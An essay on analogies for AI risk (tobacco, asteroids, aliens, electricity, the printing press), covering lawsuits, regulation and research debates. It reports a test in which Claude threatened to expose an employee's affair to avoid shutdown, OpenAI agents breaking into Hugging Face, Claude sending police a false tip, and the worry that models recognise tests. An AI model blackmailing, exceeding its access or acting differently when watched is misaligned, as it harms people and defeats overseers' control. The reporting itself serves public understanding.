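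AI resembles oil more than tobacco in several respects. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, whereas oil has heated homes and moved food for people who then share the damage with everyone else. Exxon's managers also had a forecast of harm rather than patients who were already sick, and AI executives are in roughly the same position. Tobacco companies are more familiar as wrongdoers, but a speaker who compares AI to cigarettes has to explain why hundreds of millions of people find AI useful.

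### How the record compares with AI companies

| Cigarette companies | AI companies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Their own staff knew the product did harm | Their own staff forecast severe harm, but disagree about how likely it is | Matching, roughly |
| They denied the harm in public | They publish warnings and some of their models' failures | Not matching |
| They paid for research to create doubt | They pay for much university research, for reasons nobody has documented | Unknown |
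| They lobbied against regulation | Some do, while Anthropic pays for campaigns in favour | Matching for some |
| They punished a whistleblower | Researchers have resigned and warned in public | Matching in part |
| Smokers bore most of the harm | Everybody would bear a catastrophe | Not matching |

The comparison fits worst on denial. No cigarette maker in the 1950s advertised its own laboratory's findings on tar, but Anthropic published a damaging test result about its own model, Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes the test, in which Claude acted as an email assistant at an invented company. Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Anthropic also reported that almost all the popular models it tested from other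 companies did the same, and later that a retrained Claude no longer did.

A company that publishes some failures may still hide others, and it cannot disclose failures it has not noticed. OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Claude sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder that same month, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to Fortune. These were failures of monitoring, which need a different remedy from deceit.

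### Who pays the researchers

Abdalla and Abdalla tested the part of the comparison about industry-friendly research. They checked which computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Toronto had received funding from large technology companies. Of the 33 professors who had written on the ethics of AI and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 percent) had received grants or awards directly from those companies. The number rises to 32 when doctoral funding and past jobs are included.

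Among AI ethics professors, 58 percent had direct company funding, the same share as among all professors working on AI (48 of 83). Across computer science the share was 52 percent. So the companies were funding AI research in general, and ethicists were no more or less likely to be funded than their colleagues. This is a weaker parallel to a tobacco council whose lawyers picked projects by the answers they might produce. The study found closer parallels elsewhere, such as leaked instructions for Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers.

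Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company money biases research without anyone intending it, since a professor who needs a grant will tend to propose questions that the funder likes. They do not accuse the companies of plotting, because nobody has forced the companies to open their files as courts forced the cigarette makers to. They admit that they chose tobacco partly because it provokes disgust. The first academics to read their work saw no problem with company money until they imagined a health conference paid for by cigarette makers. The comparison is a fair way to prompt people to apply one standard to both cases, but it does not show that AI research is corrupt.

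### Campaign money and whistleblowers

Tobacco companies mostly fought regulation together, but AI companies are on both sides of the debate over it. According to *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025), Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. The largest of those groups, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million.

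A company that supports regulation may still be behaving like a tobacco firm. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that put American cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration, and its smaller rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because the limits on advertising would help the best-known brand. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against Anthropic, saying it was using dubious studies to scare legislators into regulating freely downloadable models out of existence.

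Critics accuse AI companies both of hiding dangers and of inflating them. A single company could do both, by exaggerating a distant catastrophe while playing down recent harm its chatbot did to a teenager. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute comes close to this view in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, arguing that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to present harm.

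Tobacco's best-known whistleblower was Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson. He went on *60 Minutes* in 1996 despite a confidentiality agreement, and the company sued him. The closest parallel in AI came in 2024, when journalists revealed that departing OpenAI staff had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story broke. A Californian law now protects employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

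By contrast, when Coxon and Hubinger spoke out in September 2026, their opponents called them useful to Anthropic more than disloyal. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Darren Jones, a former British minister, who noted that some people dismissed such warnings as "marketing hype" ahead of a stock market listing. Jones still asked for an international treaty.

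### From Instagram to chatbots

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked company research, including a slide stating that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. At the hearing where she testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the big technology companies now faced their Big Tobacco moment. Lawyers took up the comparison. Because American law protects websites from most suits over what their users post, they sued over the design of the product, arguing that the companies had built it to be addictive and concealed the harm.

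In 2026, lawsuits against social media companies began to succeed. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. On 9 June the judge refused to set the verdict aside (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The $6 million award was tiny for companies of that size (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). In a separate case, New Mexico won $375 million in penalties from Meta, which was also ordered to pay a further $567 million for children's mental health.

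Then, on 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 48 states. Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) lists the terms, which needed a court's approval:

- up to $18 billion over ten years
- a two-hour daily limit for teenagers that only a parent can lift
- no push notifications during school hours
- age checks, and an independent auditor

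Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts". They come to at most $1.8 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, and Meta's shares rose on the day. The features and the auditor will probably change Meta's behaviour more than the money will.

Meta also made about 30 percent of the money depend on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and paying a matching sum. The tobacco settlement also led to measures aimed at rivals. Companies that signed it had to charge more than those that did not, so the states passed laws making the others set money aside as well. For AI, these measures are the most useful part of either settlement, because a careful company's main complaint is that careless rivals will take its customers. But state laws can only reach companies that sell in America.

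Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over chatbots in June, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, describes the suit as a likely model for others. Stan (2026) argues in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that AI companies have fewer defences than social media companies did. Courts have declined to treat a chatbot's words as user posts, because the company's own system wrote them. In October eight more states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of the claims resembled those against Meta and that the states shared the same lawyers.

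The eight states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves. OpenAI replied that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures weaken the comparison with cigarettes, which addict most regular users. They are weaker evidence against the states' claims, because a low average can include a few people who talk to a chatbot all night.

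Unlike climate policy, this comparison appeals to Republicans. Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), though the 42 who sued Meta in 2023 came from both parties. In the Senate, Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a bill in 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. It would set an age limit for chatbots like the one for tobacco.

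### What the tobacco remedies would do about a catastrophe

The tobacco comparison implies liability, forced disclosure, age and advertising limits, and warning labels. These policies suit harm that has already happened to people who can describe it to a jury.

Age limits and advertising rules could protect children from a manipulative chatbot, but they would do nothing about a misaligned superintelligence, because they control only who uses a product. Labels warn buyers about the risks they are taking, but most of the people AI might kill would not be its buyers. Labels also helped the cigarette companies, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the federally required warning blocked some lawsuits over failure to warn. Second-hand smoke is a better precedent, because once governments accepted that smoke harmed bystanders, they went beyond advising smokers and banned smoking in workplaces.

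The prospect of liability can make a company careful before a disaster, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It has a twentieth of the incentive it should have, and after human extinction no court would exist to award damages. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed, as a partial solution, that courts add punitive damages for the larger risk when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous. The break-ins of 2026 are the sort of incident he means.

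In its stock market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes that warning and asks for a court order rather than damages, which makes sense when the feared harm lies in the future. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the aim as a freeze on the companies' models.

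Minnesota's lawyers needed 35 million pages to show that the cigarette makers had lied, whereas the nonprofits quote what AI executives have said openly. Altman, for example, said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world," and Amodei has estimated a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the nonprofits write. They add that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and recent break-ins give that claim some support. Their case is therefore about the companies' failure to act, which Amodei's candour does not excuse.

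One difficulty with the suit is that a judge would have to treat an executive's degree of belief as proof of an unfair business practice. The suit could also discourage frank warnings. If they become the plaintiffs' best evidence, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, as tobacco lawyers did. Requiring every developer to disclose its safety tests, as with incident reports, would avoid this.

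If the case reached discovery, the evidence would help even if the nonprofits lost at trial. It could show whether the companies' private estimates and test results match their public ones, and would settle much of the dispute between people who think the warnings are hype and people who think they are too mild. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a legal duty of care for chatbot companies. A duty like this would give courts a standard for judging the evidence. But the proposal is about children and chatbots, and reasonable care is much harder to define for a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

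### Greed and engineering

Many AI safety researchers dislike the tobacco comparison because it blames a technical danger on bad people. Cigarette companies knew what their product did and could have stopped the harm by being honest or closing their factories, but an AI company with good intentions might still build a misaligned system by accident. AI executives also don't gain from misaligned systems the way tobacco executives gained from addiction, because a system that escapes control threatens their own families too. People who are told that greed is the problem may be satisfied when a government or a charity takes over AI development, though neither would know any better how to make a superintelligence safe.

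The reply is that incentives determine how much risk engineers take, even when nobody is wicked, because they affect how long a company tests a model, whether it delays a release and whose objections it overrules. Amodei, quoted by Rogelberg, has described being under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and the researcher Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Anthropic then dropped its general promise to pause, citing competitors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm four years later because it could not otherwise raise the money for computing power.

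The objection and the reply can both be right, which limits what the comparison can support. Better incentives would make companies look harder for misalignment and wait longer when they found it, but the companies would still lack a method for removing it. A speaker can acknowledge both points by blaming the terms on which the companies compete, which a legislature can change, rather than the executives' characters. The speaker also needs to describe the industry's conduct precisely. "They are just like Big Tobacco" can be answered by pointing out that Anthropic publishes its own failures, whereas "they say it could kill us, and they are still selling it" is true of several of the companies.

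## An asteroid strike or an alien arrival

Comparing AI companies to cigarette makers puts the blame on an industry but doesn't address what its products might become. Two other comparisons are about superintelligence itself. People who compare it to an asteroid strike usually mean that the world is ignoring a known threat, while those who compare it to an alien arrival usually mean that a more capable mind is coming and nobody knows its aims.

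### Don't Look Up

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave the fullest version of the asteroid comparison in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay that TIME published on 25 April 2023. Tegmark (2023) asked readers to imagine that a large asteroid was heading for Earth and that half of all astronomers thought it at least 10 percent likely to wipe out humanity. In that case, he would expect an urgent programme to deflect it. He wrote that half of AI researchers say much the same about AI, but that the main responses have been denial, mockery and resignation. The figure comes from the AI Impacts survey that Harari also used for his aeroplane comparison.

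In the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, astronomers find a comet heading for Earth and can't get politicians or television hosts to take it seriously. The film is a satire of the world's response to climate change, but Tegmark thinks it fits AI better. He later told TIME that it showed where we are heading.

Most of the essay restates common opinions about AI as opinions about the asteroid. "It won't hit us for a long time" stands for the computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" stands for the objection that China might not join a six-month pause in AI training. The analogy works well against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from bias or job losses, since nobody would keep quiet about an asteroid to protect the debate on climate change.

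However, the jokes are only fair if the threat is real. In the film, people can eventually see the comet by looking up, whereas a sceptic about superintelligence in 2023 was disputing a forecast. Sceptics who thought machines could never match human intelligence have since lost ground. Tegmark challenged them to name the tasks that AI would never do, and by May 2026 AI had resolved a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Geoffrey Hinton considers this a landmark, according to *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But someone can expect very capable AI and still expect it to be safe, and that can't be settled by looking, as the comet's existence could.

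### What the asteroid gets wrong

Nobody builds asteroids, so comparing AI to one leaves out the people responsible for the danger. The comparison also implies that the solution is a major engineering project, although the most direct way to avoid a dangerous AI system is for some companies not to build it. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, notes that Elon Musk said AI would hit people "like an asteroid" and then founded an AI company.

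Astronomers also calculate the odds of an impact by working out which orbits fit their observations of an asteroid and what share of those orbits hit the Earth. Each new observation narrows the range. In February 2025 the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike in December 2032 reached about 3 percent, and within a week further observations had brought it close to zero. Another year of observing AI will not bring down the AI researchers' 10 percent estimate in the same way. Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent and says the number means "nobody's got a clue", according to the podcast page *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*.

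A real asteroid has no benefits to weigh against the danger. The film's writers invented one by having a technology billionaire persuade the president to call off the deflection and mine the comet instead. Tegmark uses the episode to mock people who want superintelligence for its value, but concedes that AI which shared human goals might help to end disease and poverty. Pursuing superintelligence may be a bad bet, but it could bring benefits. That possibility also means humanity is not all on one side. Every government would lose from an asteroid strike, while a government that built AI ahead of its rivals might expect to gain, at least until it lost control.

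The least obvious mismatch is that the film's scientists know how to deflect the comet, but politics stops them. NASA tested a real deflection method in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Tegmark admits that AI safety researchers have no trustworthy plan for superintelligence. A pause would give them time to look for one, but that is harder to ask of the public than permission to launch a rocket.

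Tegmark drops the asteroid comparison whenever he explains why a superintelligence would kill people. He writes that humans wiped out the West African black rhino because they were smarter and had other plans for its horns and habitat, not because they hated it. He also writes that both sides in the race with China could lose control to "alien digital minds".

### The email and the landing party

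The best-known alien comparison comes from Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) in *Stephen Hawking*, an article for The Independent whose four signatories included Tegmark. They asked what people would do if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought people would surely not just tell the aliens to call on arrival, yet that this was more or less what the world was doing about AI.

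Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the US Senate a shorter version of the alien comparison in July 2023. He quoted Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control once they surpassed us. Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, said it was as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and got the automatic reply "Humanity is currently out of the office." He added that humanity was now back and had read the message. The joke targets the people who ignored the warning and depends very little on what the aliens are like.

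In May 2023 Hinton told The Spectator, in *‘We may be history’* (2023), that with AI it was as though aliens had landed and people had not quite realised because the aliens "speak very good English". He has kept the image since, though on the podcast he spoke of an alien fleet seen through a telescope. In May 2026 he gave a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose title asked whether we are creating alien beings, and he discussed how people might live alongside them, according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026).

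Yuval Harari's main concern is who makes decisions. Taylor reports that at a festival in London on 12 September 2023, he said a person had to make the decision to bomb Hiroshima because atom bombs cannot make decisions, whereas AI can. He also said people would be terrified if he announced that an alien species would land in five years and might cure cancer but would take control of the world. The difference with AI, he said, was that the threat was "coming from California". He used "alien" to mean that the intelligence was not organic.

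In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe alien birds with strong feelings about the stones in their nests. A reader who finds these values odd but not stupid understands that an intelligent creature can want things that mean nothing to anyone else. According to *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review of the book, the birds take up six pages, and the book also uses the Aztecs, confidently awaiting the Spanish, to show that people may not foresee the means a superior opponent will use.

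### What aliens add

In all these versions, the threat can choose how to act, which hazard comparisons leave out. An alien fleet could shoot down NASA's spacecraft, hide, or offer one country a deal in return for calling off the launch.

The alien comparison also helps separate competence from kindness. Some listeners have met only human intelligence and assume that a very intelligent system would be wise enough to leave them alone. An alien is an easy way to suggest a different kind of intelligence. It need not be malicious, just as Tegmark's rhino hunters were not.

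### What aliens have not read

Real aliens would arrive knowing little about us, while language models learn from a vast amount of human writing. Russell told the same Senate hearing that they probably absorb "all-too-human goals" as they learn to imitate us. This makes the aims of AI less mysterious, though not necessarily safer, because people lie and seek power too. In July 2025 Hinton gave the example of the model that threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports him saying that nobody had trained it to do so and that it had learned from text on the internet.

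AI also arrives in steps, so people have chances to prepare that an alien fleet would not give them. Hundreds of millions of people have used the current models, researchers have tested each version, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning that left people able to respond. The standard reply is I. J. Good's 1965 argument, which Tegmark quotes, that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so the later steps could follow one another very quickly. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research makes that reply harder to dismiss, but Good's argument applies only to the last few steps.

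Thirdly, the makers of an AI system shape it. They choose the training text and decide which behaviour to reward, and Anthropic reported that a retrained Claude no longer resorted to blackmail in its test. This influence gives weight to Barnett's question about why nobody compares AI to a golden retriever. Hinton relies on the same fact when he says, in Lichtenberg's account, that nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. His comparison treats developers as parents, a role they would not have with an arriving alien.

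But shaping behaviour is easier than shaping aims. Developers can see what a model writes and does, but Russell said of language models that "we don't even know what their objectives are". If a model stops attempting blackmail in tests after retraining, it may have given up blackmail, or it may only have learned to recognise when it is being tested.

### Good English and unknown aims

Many people who hear human-like speech conclude that something human must be behind it. Those who fear misalignment answer that a system trained to predict text learns to write in any voice the text contains, so its courtesy is evidence of what the training rewarded. Yudkowsky has compared the AI to an unseen actress and the friendly assistant to the character she plays. An actress can play a kind nurse well whether or not she likes patients.

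This removes one source of reassurance, but it doesn't show that the aims are bad, since many people who play villains are kind, as are some who play nurses. An audience that can't tell what the aims are needs separate evidence, such as the recent break-ins, to conclude that it should worry.

Days after Hinton told a New York conference that companies were making new beings, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that they were making "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of real beings. He argues that similar words do not show similar experience. This is a good objection to the word "being" but a weaker one to the warning, because a system need not be conscious to be dangerous. Tegmark made that point in 2023 by asking whether someone chased by a heat-seeking missile would take comfort from hearing that AI can't be conscious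 or have goals. A speaker who describes only what the systems do loses very little and avoids an argument about consciousness that can't be settled in ten minutes.

### Preparing, halting and uniting

The four main users of the alien comparison ask for quite different things.

| Speaker | What the aliens illustrate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2023 | People ignored an early warning | Outside testing, a national agency, a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers |
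| Harari, 2023 | AI can decide, and so can take control | No free speech for bots, no bots posing as people, a tax on large AI investments |
| Hinton, since 2023 | Fluent speech hides what has arrived | Research on AI that cares about people, as a mother cares for a baby |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A clever mind need not share our values | A worldwide halt to work on superintelligence |

None of these remedies would be much use against real aliens. Kill switches, taxes on investors, maternal instincts and a halt all depend on people building the newcomer, and people would not have built the aliens. The comparison can explain why superintelligence might be dangerous, but the speaker has to argue for the policy separately, because on its own the comparison suggests preparing for an arrival.

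The alien analogy can support a halt if the aliens are invited, because people can withdraw an invitation, just as they can choose not to build the AI. Russell has also likened the project to inviting a superior species to come and be our slaves. Hawking warned in 2010 that advanced aliens would probably destroy us, and in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. In *Intelligent Machines*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) observed that the two warnings together could mean that people should neither look for advanced civilisations nor try to build superior machines.

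Both comparisons also imply that rivals should unite. Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced a threat from aliens. Hinton has the same hope when he proposes that America and China work together on the risk of losing control of AI, since neither government wants that. Aztec history is less encouraging. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the capital two years later with the help of smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies who wanted to be rid of Aztec rule. People who could have united against the newcomers used them against an old enemy instead. A country that hurries to build superintelligence to beat a rival would be doing something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztec example to warn about unfamiliar weapons, but it supports this warning at least as well.

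### Sounding like science fiction

When Hinton spoke on alien beings in July 2025, the moderator introduced the session by asking why, if AI wasn't enough, one shouldn't "make it extraterrestrial". She was joking, but a hostile listener could say the same in earnest. The 2014 article began by conceding that it was tempting to dismiss intelligent machines as mere science fiction, since a film about one was in cinemas that week. Ten years later, Hinton was still answering that charge in his Nobel Prize banquet speech, where he insisted that the new beings were no longer science fiction.

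Researchers have begun to test whether the label weakens a warning. Most of the other claims about how audiences react rest on the speakers' intuition. Tegmark assumed that people would mobilise against an asteroid with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, although they fail to do so in the film on which he based his essay. Rethink Priorities' survey suggests that asteroids come to mind more readily than AI, but a familiar comparison is not necessarily persuasive. The studies linking human-like metaphors to excessive trust give some indirect support to Hinton's idea that AI's good English conceals the danger. In his abstract for another lecture, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton promised only to "speculate" about why the public is not more scared.

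Harari's prediction of terror looks the weakest. Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) cites a 2002 Roper poll in which most Americans were comfortable with, and even excited by, the discovery of an extraterrestrial culture, and speculates that Hawking's fears would remind them of a bad film. The poll is more than twenty years old, and it asked about discovering aliens, which is much milder than having them take over. Still, a speaker who mentions aliens to frighten an audience may find that some listeners would like to meet them.

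## Electricity, fire, the printing press and Y2K

An alien landing would be unlike anything people have lived through. Many executives and economists prefer normalising comparisons.

Electricity is the most popular of these comparisons. "AI is the new electricity," said the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, in a talk covered by insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017). Ng meant that AI would have effects as broad as those of electricity, which had changed farming, transport, communication and manufacturing. He also wanted the government to support people who lose their jobs to AI and pay them to study, according to Lynch (2017), who reported on his visit to Stanford's business school.

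Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a town hall televised by MSNBC in January 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. He added that fire also kills people, who had to learn to overcome its downsides. In April 2024 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told the bank's shareholders that AI might prove as transformational as the printing press, the steam engine or the internet. Sceptics of catastrophe cite Y2K to argue that experts have predicted disaster before, governments paid to prevent it, and almost nothing happened.

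Comparing AI to electricity, fire or the printing press implies in each case that society should spread the technology widely, regulate particular uses of it, and help schools, employers and courts adapt. Any blame falls on those who get in the way. A government that wants to adopt AI before its rivals do can also use the electricity comparison to call for a race. The Y2K comparison implies that people should discount the warnings about AI.

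### Forty years to rewire a factory

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Most factories then ran on a single steam engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, with belts running down to each machine. The first owners to go electric often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. *AI's three stage revolution* describes how engineers later gave every machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines to follow the flow of materials through the building.

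According to Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), the economist Chad Syverson told a conference that at least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, three decades after the first working alternating-current motor. Steam was slower still, taking nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity figures, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*

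This is hard to reconcile with Ng's forecast. He told the Stanford audience in 2017 that he struggled to think of an industry AI would not transform "in the next several years". Taken literally, his analogy suggested a date closer to the 2050s.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build the strongest version of the electricity comparison around that delay. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

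They describe four stages in the spread of a technology. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to make good use of it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only the first. One of their examples is a hospital program for detecting sepsis, which did well in its maker's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The program had been using whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave the answer away. Another example is the self-driving car. A chess program can learn by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades of trial and error on public roads, because their failures could kill people.

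People also use AI less than adoption figures suggest. A survey from August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this amounted to 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish *deployment*, making a product available, from *diffusion*, people changing how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

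The argument does not need AI to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to accept it because a new model disappoints or reject it because of a breakthrough. AI's feats in 2026, such as solving a problem that Erdős left open, therefore do not refute the economic half of the thesis. In May 2026 they could cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects their views on safety but accepts that average growth and unemployment below 5 percent are what a normal technology would produce. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel told historians in November that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", a remark published in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

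Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title than "AI as Normal Technology", though it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell admires the phrase as a bumper sticker but expects people to misread it. The reviewer also notes that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, so a lobbyist who cites it against all regulation is misusing it. Some critics of technology dislike the phrase for another reason. Audrey Watters, who writes about computers in schools, called her November lecture *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). To a teacher who doesn't want chatbots in the classroom, "normal" can sound as if somebody else has already decided to use them.

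### The missing quadrant

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November to launch a research organisation. Their chart has two axes, one for how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society and one for how seriously they take the obstacles in its way.

Many heads of AI companies expect AI to change a great deal and give little weight to the obstacles, since they expect superintelligence to overcome them. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, which is why they concentrate on slowing the models down. People with the opposite view want to protect existing professions and rules from AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect both large changes and serious obstacles. In medicine, for example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without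 making them less safe. Electrification supports their view, because factories gained from motors only after managers rebuilt the workplace.

The three also take AI that improves AI more seriously than the 2025 essay did. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained that they barely discussed it because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine. In a footnote to their guide, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. Measuring progress towards self-improvement is now first on the three's research agenda. They think AI has advanced quickly on tasks whose results are easy to check and lags on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for them. On the day they published, Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated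 research. The two reports could both be true, because much of the work of improving a model is writing code and running experiments that produce a score.

### Harm does not wait for the office

Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more reliably than it delays the dangers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company, so they base their argument about misuse instead on how much a new capability helps attackers compared with defenders.

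They want governments to tilt that balance through *resilience*, meaning many defences spread across society, such as firms that repair software flaws quickly and DNA suppliers that check their orders. They contrast this with keeping dangerous models out of circulation, which depends on a single barrier. They argue that such a barrier could work for bombs, because bombs need enriched uranium, but that a determined state can match the leading AI models within months. They are also wary of measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies for what criminals might do, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. But they see value in testing models before release if it gives defenders time to prepare.

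Misalignment is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue in their 2025 guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that keeping control of AI does not seem particularly hard even if its aims are wrong. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that stronger security would have contained it. That is a fair answer, but it makes their claim about deployment true mostly by definition, and OpenAI did not find control easy, since it took days to notice the break-in.

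Resilience also tends to improve after something has gone wrong. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators tightened the automatic halts on trading. This way of learning works if the first accident is survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic controls designed for superintelligence would do great damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for instance by concentrating it in a few hands. The history of electricity is little help in deciding whether too little control or too much would be the worse mistake, because no electrical fault could have killed everybody.

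### Codes for fire and wires

Society learned to manage fire and electricity slowly and after serious harm, which people who cite them as reassuring precedents tend to leave out. London banned thatched roofs in the Middle Ages, but much of the city still burned in 1666. Parliament then required new houses to be built of brick or stone. American cities strung up electric wires in the 1880s with few common rules, and the wires started fires and killed repairmen. The first national electrical code appeared in 1897, fifteen years after Edison's power station opened.

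Insurers were behind much of the early work on electrical safety, since they paid for fire damage. In 1894 they began funding the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on American appliances. The comparison with electricity therefore implies inspections and product testing for AI, so it is a poor argument for leaving AI alone. It also supports regulating uses of AI rather than research, because electrical codes cover wiring and appliances, and studying electricity requires no permit.

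Two parts of that history apply poorly to AI. Insurers may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, so they have less power to impose standards. Testing is also less reliable. A toaster that passes its test behaves the same way in a kitchen, but an AI system can choose its actions and may recognise a test, so it may behave differently in use.

### Printing and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. Martin Luther began his protest against the Church in 1517, and printers spread it across Germany within weeks. More than a century of religious conflict followed, ending in the Thirty Years' War, which killed several million people in central Europe. The printing press is therefore a poor example for reassuring people about AI, because society suffered great harm while adapting to it.

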